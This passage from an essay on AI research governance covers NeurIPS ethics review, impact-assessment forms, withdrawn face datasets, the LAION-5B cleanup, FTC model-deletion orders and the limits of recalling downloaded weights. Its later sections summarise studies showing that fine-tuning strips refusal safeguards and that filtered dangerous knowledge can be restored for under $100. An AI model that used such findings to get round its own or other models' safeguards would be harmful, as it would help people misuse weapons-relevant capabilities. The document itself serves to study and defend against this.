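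There is some evidence for the reply, but it is thin. Luccioni and colleagues write that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford set up internal reviews and cited the NeurIPS process as one reason. An internal review can reach a project much earlier than a conference can. However, this account of the NeurIPS process's influence comes from its organisers, and Microsoft Research's ethics programme is older than that process.

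The share of papers flagged in the dataset track also fell, from 25% in 2022 to 11% in 2023. The 2023 chairs saw this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously, but reviewers may have become less willing to flag papers, or the many new submissions may have involved less sensitive data. The flagging rate across the whole conference rose again the following year.

Studies of the 2020 statements cannot show whether the requirement changed researchers' early choices. It was new that year, so many authors had probably designed their projects before they heard of it. Any effect on early choices would appear in later papers, but by then NeurIPS had dropped the separate statement that made authors' answers easy to find and compare.

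A better test would look at what researchers did instead of what they wrote. An investigator could count how often submissions involve a practice that the ethics guidelines discourage, such as using a dataset that its creators have withdrawn, and compare NeurIPS with a similar conference without the rule, before and after 2020. If the practice fell from 8% to 3% of submissions at NeurIPS and from 8% to 6% at the other conference, the rule would be a plausible cause of three of the five percentage points. The count would have to include rejected papers, because review could make the practice rarer among accepted papers without changing how research is done. Dated laboratory records could then show whether teams switched datasets at the planning stage or just before the deadline. If the objection is right, teams will have changed the wording of their papers without changing these early choices.

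### Asking the same questions earlier

A more direct solution is to ask researchers the questions while their work is still under way. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2024), in *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers*, developed a form called the Societal Impact Assessment template. It covers the intended uses of the research, the people it could affect, its possible benefits and harms, and ways to reduce the harms. Wortman Vaughan had been one of the NeurIPS programme chairs who introduced the checklist.

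The team first interviewed 25 researchers with experience at 12 technology companies and asked them to try a draft of the form on a paper they had already made public. Another 16 people who had worked on impact assessments or responsible computing criticised the form. The team revised it throughout this process and tested the seventh version.

The interviews help explain why impact statements are often thin. Many researchers believed their work affected society only when a product team used it. They often did not know when or how that would happen and had little say in it, so they left the responsibility to the product team. The researchers also described company cultures that reward speed, misunderstandings about what counts as societal impact, and a lack of tools and support. A longer form can help with the misunderstandings and the lack of tools and support, but it cannot give researchers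 influence over a product.

For the trial, 15 interns at a large American technology company, mostly doctoral students, had one week to complete the form for an ongoing project. They then answered a survey and gave an interview about how easy the form was to use and whether it had helped them identify affected people, benefits and harms. Their answers showed that the form had both strengths and limitations.

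The best-documented change in the study is to the form, which improved through criticism from the people who would have to use it. The trial could not establish that the interns' projects became safer, because it measured the interns' opinions after a week and had no comparison group. Deng and colleagues also did not analyse what the interns had written, because that would have revealed details of unpublished work, so there is no independent evidence that the answers were better than the 2020 statements. Full-time staff might have reacted differently. The team had wanted to recruit them, but they were reluctant to give up the time, and some feared that competitors would learn of their ideas.

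Even so, the trial shows that researchers can answer questions designed for publication while they can still act on the answers. For example, a team planning to record volunteers for a voice-imitation system may realise, when it fills in the form, that fraudsters could use the system to impersonate people. It can then ask the volunteers for consent that covers this risk, or plan to give the model only to approved users. If the team first filled in the form at submission, it could still limit access to the model, but it would have to ask every volunteer for new consent or discard recordings it had already used.

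A conference could encourage earlier impact assessment by asking authors when they first assessed the impact of their work and what they changed as a result. A company could require the form at the start of a project and an update before publication. Earlier assessments would be harder to review independently, though. Outsiders can read a submitted paper, but earlier in a project, the secrecy that prevented Deng and colleagues from checking the interns' answers would also keep out most independent reviewers.

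### Research that companies do not publish

Company researchers submit a great deal of work to NeurIPS. Of the papers accepted in 2020, 6% came entirely from companies and another 32% from companies and universities together. Google contributed to 13%. But a company decides which of its projects become papers, and it has good commercial reasons to withhold a training method that gives it a lead over its rivals.

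Conference review covers only submitted papers, so it misses models that a company uses only in-house, methods it keeps secret, and unpublished product development. It also misses results that a company announces in a blog post or a report on its own website, where no outside reviewer can ask for changes first. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were research models, but no conference had an opportunity to review them before the attack. A company that does submit a paper can withdraw it if it dislikes the reviewers' questions. Authors withdrew 29% of flagged papers in 2021, compared with 20% of all submissions, although weak technical reviews may explain much of the difference.

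The industry study has a similar limitation, because Deng and colleagues recruited people who publish in peer-reviewed journals and conferences. Researchers on secret projects may face stronger pressure to move fast and answer to fewer outsiders. A company could use the form on such projects, but outsiders would not know whether anyone had filled it in honestly or acted on it. To find out, a government would have to ask for the assessments itself, as California does with summaries of the risks from internal use.

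## Withdrawing datasets and models after release

Conference reviewers see a paper before publication, but its dataset or model may stay in use for years afterwards. If somebody discovers a problem in that time, the owner can withdraw the dataset or model, and a regulator can sometimes order a company to delete it. The public mostly hears about these late decisions. In the incident database that Chappidi and Singh studied, organisations had abandoned 85% of the systems after deployment. The effect of a withdrawal depends largely on how many other people already have copies.

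### Face datasets that stayed in use

In April 2019, two large datasets for training face and person recognition went offline. MS-Celeb-1M, from Microsoft, contained photographs of well-known people, and DukeMTMC contained video recorded on the campus of Duke University. Critics had objected to how the creators collected the images and how other researchers used them. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) checked whether the withdrawals had worked. They also studied Labeled Faces in the Wild, an older face dataset that its creators had not withdrawn.

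The researchers listed papers that cited each dataset or the datasets and models that other people had made from it. Peng then read a sample of 946 and recorded which had actually used the data.

| | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing the dataset or a derivative | 1,404 | 1,393 |
| Papers in the sample | 276 | 275 |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Original data | Still on two download sites | Not found |
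| Derived datasets still offering original images | 5 | 2 |
| GitHub repositories still offering trained models | 20 | None found |

The sample covered about a fifth of the papers, so the full totals for 2020 would be roughly 275 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 370 of DukeMTMC. These are minimum estimates, because the researchers kept finding derivatives that were missing from their list. In an earlier post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, they had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, many from the field's leading conferences.

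The researchers could not find the original DukeMTMC dataset anywhere. Most people were using derivatives such as DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of images of individual people cropped from the video. Derivatives can also cause new problems. Of the 41 that the researchers examined across all three datasets, 21 made a new application possible and seven added labels, such as gender, race or "attractiveness".

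The creators also did little to discourage further use. Microsoft told a reporter that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over", which gave nobody a reason to stop using it. A creator of DukeMTMC apologised for breaking an ethics board's rules, but not through an official channel.

When Microsoft emptied the MS-Celeb-1M website, it also removed the dataset's licence, which allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution of the data or its derivatives. Peng and colleagues found 18 repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M under licences that allowed commercial use. Microsoft was well placed to object because it owns GitHub, which hosted the repositories, but the licence did not make clear whether its rules applied to trained models.

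A better withdrawal would leave the dataset's page online, with the licence and a clear explanation of why nobody should use the data. Conferences could then ask authors to justify any further use. Similar proposals exist for retracted scientific papers, which also remain in use. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) estimates that about 12,200 of 38,422 retracted papers are still in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. For 79% of a sample of these papers, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction, so the training data usually lacks the notice that a person may find on the publisher's website.

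Some problems with a dataset become visible only after years of use. When Labeled Faces in the Wild appeared in 2007, face recognition was too unreliable for most commercial uses. Ethical concerns about the dataset surfaced more than a decade later, after the technology had improved and several companies had begun advertising their scores on it.

### Cleaning up LAION-5B

LAION-5B listed about 5.8 billion links to web images, with accompanying text. Developers used it to train image generators. On 19 December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’* (2024) reports more than 3,000 suspected cases, of which Thiel had validated 1,008.

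LAION, the nonprofit that published the list, took it down the same day and reissued it on 30 August 2024 as Re-LAION-5B (LAION, 2024). Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied hashes, which are short codes computed from an image file or a link. Identical files have identical hashes, so LAION could find matches without looking at the images. It removed 2,236 links this way and calls this an upper limit on the suspected links in the original dataset. But the limit covers only material the organisations knew about by July 2024, because matching hashes cannot identify an abusive image that nobody has reported.

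LAION also had to help people clean their old copies without giving them a list of abuse images. Its main new version leaves out about 65 million links, nearly all of which its filters had only rated as suspicious. Anyone with an old copy can delete the links that are missing from the new version. The illegal links are mixed in with millions of others, so comparing the two versions does not reveal which ones they are.

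This withdrawal was much more careful than those of the face datasets, but LAION could only urge others to delete or clean their copies. The withdrawal could also have started sooner, as LAION says it first heard of the findings from a journalist, one day before Stanford published them.

Cleaning the dataset also did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford had identified an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for making explicit images. That version remained easy to download until late August 2024, when the company Runway ML took it down, eight months after LAION had withdrawn the data.

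### Orders to delete a model

A regulator can order a company to destroy what it built with improperly obtained data. The US Federal Trade Commission has used this remedy in privacy cases. Lawyers call it algorithmic disgorgement, after the legal term for giving up the gains from wrongdoing.

The law firm Mintz (2024) traces the remedy of deleting algorithms to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had to delete any that came "in whole or in part" from data it had illegally collected from Facebook users. Akin Gump's *FTC Orders Company to Delete Algorithms* (2022) describes a later case against WW International, which allegedly collected children's data without their parents' consent through a health app for users as young as eight.

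The 2021 settlement with Everalbum shows how such an order works. Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and in 2017 it added a feature that grouped photos by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that the company later told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, but the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off until April 2019.

Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets. According to the FTC, it used the combined data to develop face recognition services that it sold to other businesses. It had promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but allegedly kept them.

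The order, which the FTC made final in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos and the face embeddings (lists of numbers describing a face) of everyone who had not expressly agreed to their use. Everalbum also had to delete any face recognition model it had developed with users' photos or videos. Requiring it to delete the whole model makes sense because one person's contribution is hard to separate from the rest of a finished model.

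The FTC required Everalbum to delete models as well as photos. Otherwise, the company could have kept selling the technology it had made from the photos. Harvard's JOLT Digest reports that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the deletion of models an "important course correction" from earlier settlements. Each violation of the final order could cost the company up to $43,280.

The FTC could enforce this order because it knew which company had the models and could penalise that company for keeping them. If Everalbum had posted its models online, deleting its own copies would not have removed the copies other people had already downloaded. The order would not have applied to those people, and the FTC might never have learned who they were.

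Companies also pass models to one another. *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), a law review article, argues that ordering companies to delete models is often a poor remedy because AI systems are "controlled by many hands". Suppose one company trains a model on stolen medical records, another adapts it to read X-rays, and a hospital buys the result. An order against only the first company leaves the X-ray system in use, while an order against all three takes a useful tool away from a hospital that did nothing wrong. That is harder for a regulator to justify once the hospital depends on the tool.

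The latest publicly reported deletion came after the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its owner, Match Group, in March 2026. OkCupid had given user photos to Clarifai, a face recognition company, in 2014, when some OkCupid executives were Clarifai investors. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted 3 million photos. Clarifai told a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

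The FTC got less from this settlement than from the one with Everalbum. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that it lacked the continuing compliance duties found in many earlier privacy orders. The agency may also be moving away from deletion. On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, 2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the federal government had already told the FTC to review its existing orders and seek to change or set aside any that unduly burden AI innovation, according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*.

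### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but not the copies that people have downloaded. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the International AI Safety Report's statement that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of existing copies.

Recalls of faulty car brakes work fairly well because most drivers want brakes that work, but people who want to misuse a model have the least reason to delete it. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% of them deleted it when asked, 100 copies would remain, and anyone who had one could make more. The developer can still close its download page and warn users. This reduces casual use, since most people look for models on a few well-known sites.

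People who have the weights can also change the model through fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Developers usually add safeguards late in training, for example by teaching a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, and these safeguards rarely survive much fine-tuning.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

O'Brien and colleagues tested a safeguard that starts earlier, in pretraining. They reasoned that dangerous knowledge would be harder to bring out of a model that had never learned it, so they trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text.

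The researchers trained one model on all the data and the others on data from which they had removed text related to biological weapons. An automatic search flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which amounted to between 8% and 10% of all documents. A milder version used a second AI model to check flagged documents in the last phase of pretraining and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

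The researchers then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% by chance. After the researchers removed questions that other models could guess, the filtered models still scored well below the unfiltered one. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each answer separately. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

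Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on text about the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or about 300 million tokens, which was more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly disabled one of those safeguards. A school that adapts a filtered model for its own lessons is therefore unlikely to weaken the protection by accident.

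Filtered models can still use dangerous information that someone gives them. They answered well when the researchers supplied a relevant passage, as a search tool might. Adding a safeguard that disrupts how a model processes dangerous topics helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood every attack. Filtering also seems to work only for precise knowledge. It does not reliably prevent abusive language or willingness to help with harmful requests, which do not depend on rare facts.

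The models were weaker than other open models of their size, and multiple-choice questions are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The models' resistance to fine-tuning was also modest, since 300 million tokens is about 1/1,800 of the original training data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to fine-tune the model could probably afford to continue longer, but they expect good data to be the main obstacle, because a comparable research dataset and its tests cost over $200,000 to make.

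Filtering seems to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This figure doesn't measure how hard it would be to teach the model medicine later. The filter was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method of removing knowledge after training.

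Two studies from October 2026 are less encouraging. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained specialised biology models without data on viruses, then trained them on the missing data. Recovering the largest model's lost performance cost about $80 in computing time. They also estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, retested the Deep Ignorance models and found that the advantage of filtering could disappear under different test conditions.

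Developers may be able to make it more expensive to restore knowledge they have kept out of a model. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained a model during pretraining to resist learning the subject. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the knowledge took more than 20 times as much text as with filtering alone. If the same increase applied to a $100 attack, it would cost more than $2,000, which might put off a curious amateur but not an organised group.

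On this evidence, filtering is worth doing because it takes few resources and hinders casual misuse, but it does not by itself justify publishing the weights of a model that would be dangerous without it. The developer also has to choose the filter before training and cannot strengthen it in copies that people have already downloaded.

### Compensation and deterrence

Late action can also help people who have already been harmed, although deleting a model does not compensate them. The FTC's announced terms for Everalbum included no payment to users, and Reuters reports that the agency had no authority to impose penalties for the violations alleged against OkCupid. Private lawsuits can do more for victims. For example, Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement with authors who had sued it over pirated books. Victims can receive such a payment even if nobody can find and delete every copy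 of the data or model.

The prospect of losing a model can also influence what the next company does, if regulators act quickly enough. Suppose a face recognition model would earn a company $1 million a year for ten years, and getting people's consent to use their photos would cost $1.5 million. If the company uses the photos without consent, it has a one-in-four chance of having to delete the model.

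If the deletion order would come after two years, the company stands to lose eight years of earnings, an expected loss of $2 million, so asking for consent is cheaper. If the order would take eight years, the expected loss is only $500,000, and the company does better by taking the photos without consent. In the OkCupid case, 12 years passed between the transfer of the photos and their deletion. If a regulator could also take away past earnings, the company would no longer benefit from delay, because its expected loss would be $2.5 million whenever the order came.

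The same threat could make a company more careful about publishing a model's weights, since the company is easy to identify and has money to lose. The threat would have little effect on an anonymous person who has already downloaded the weights.
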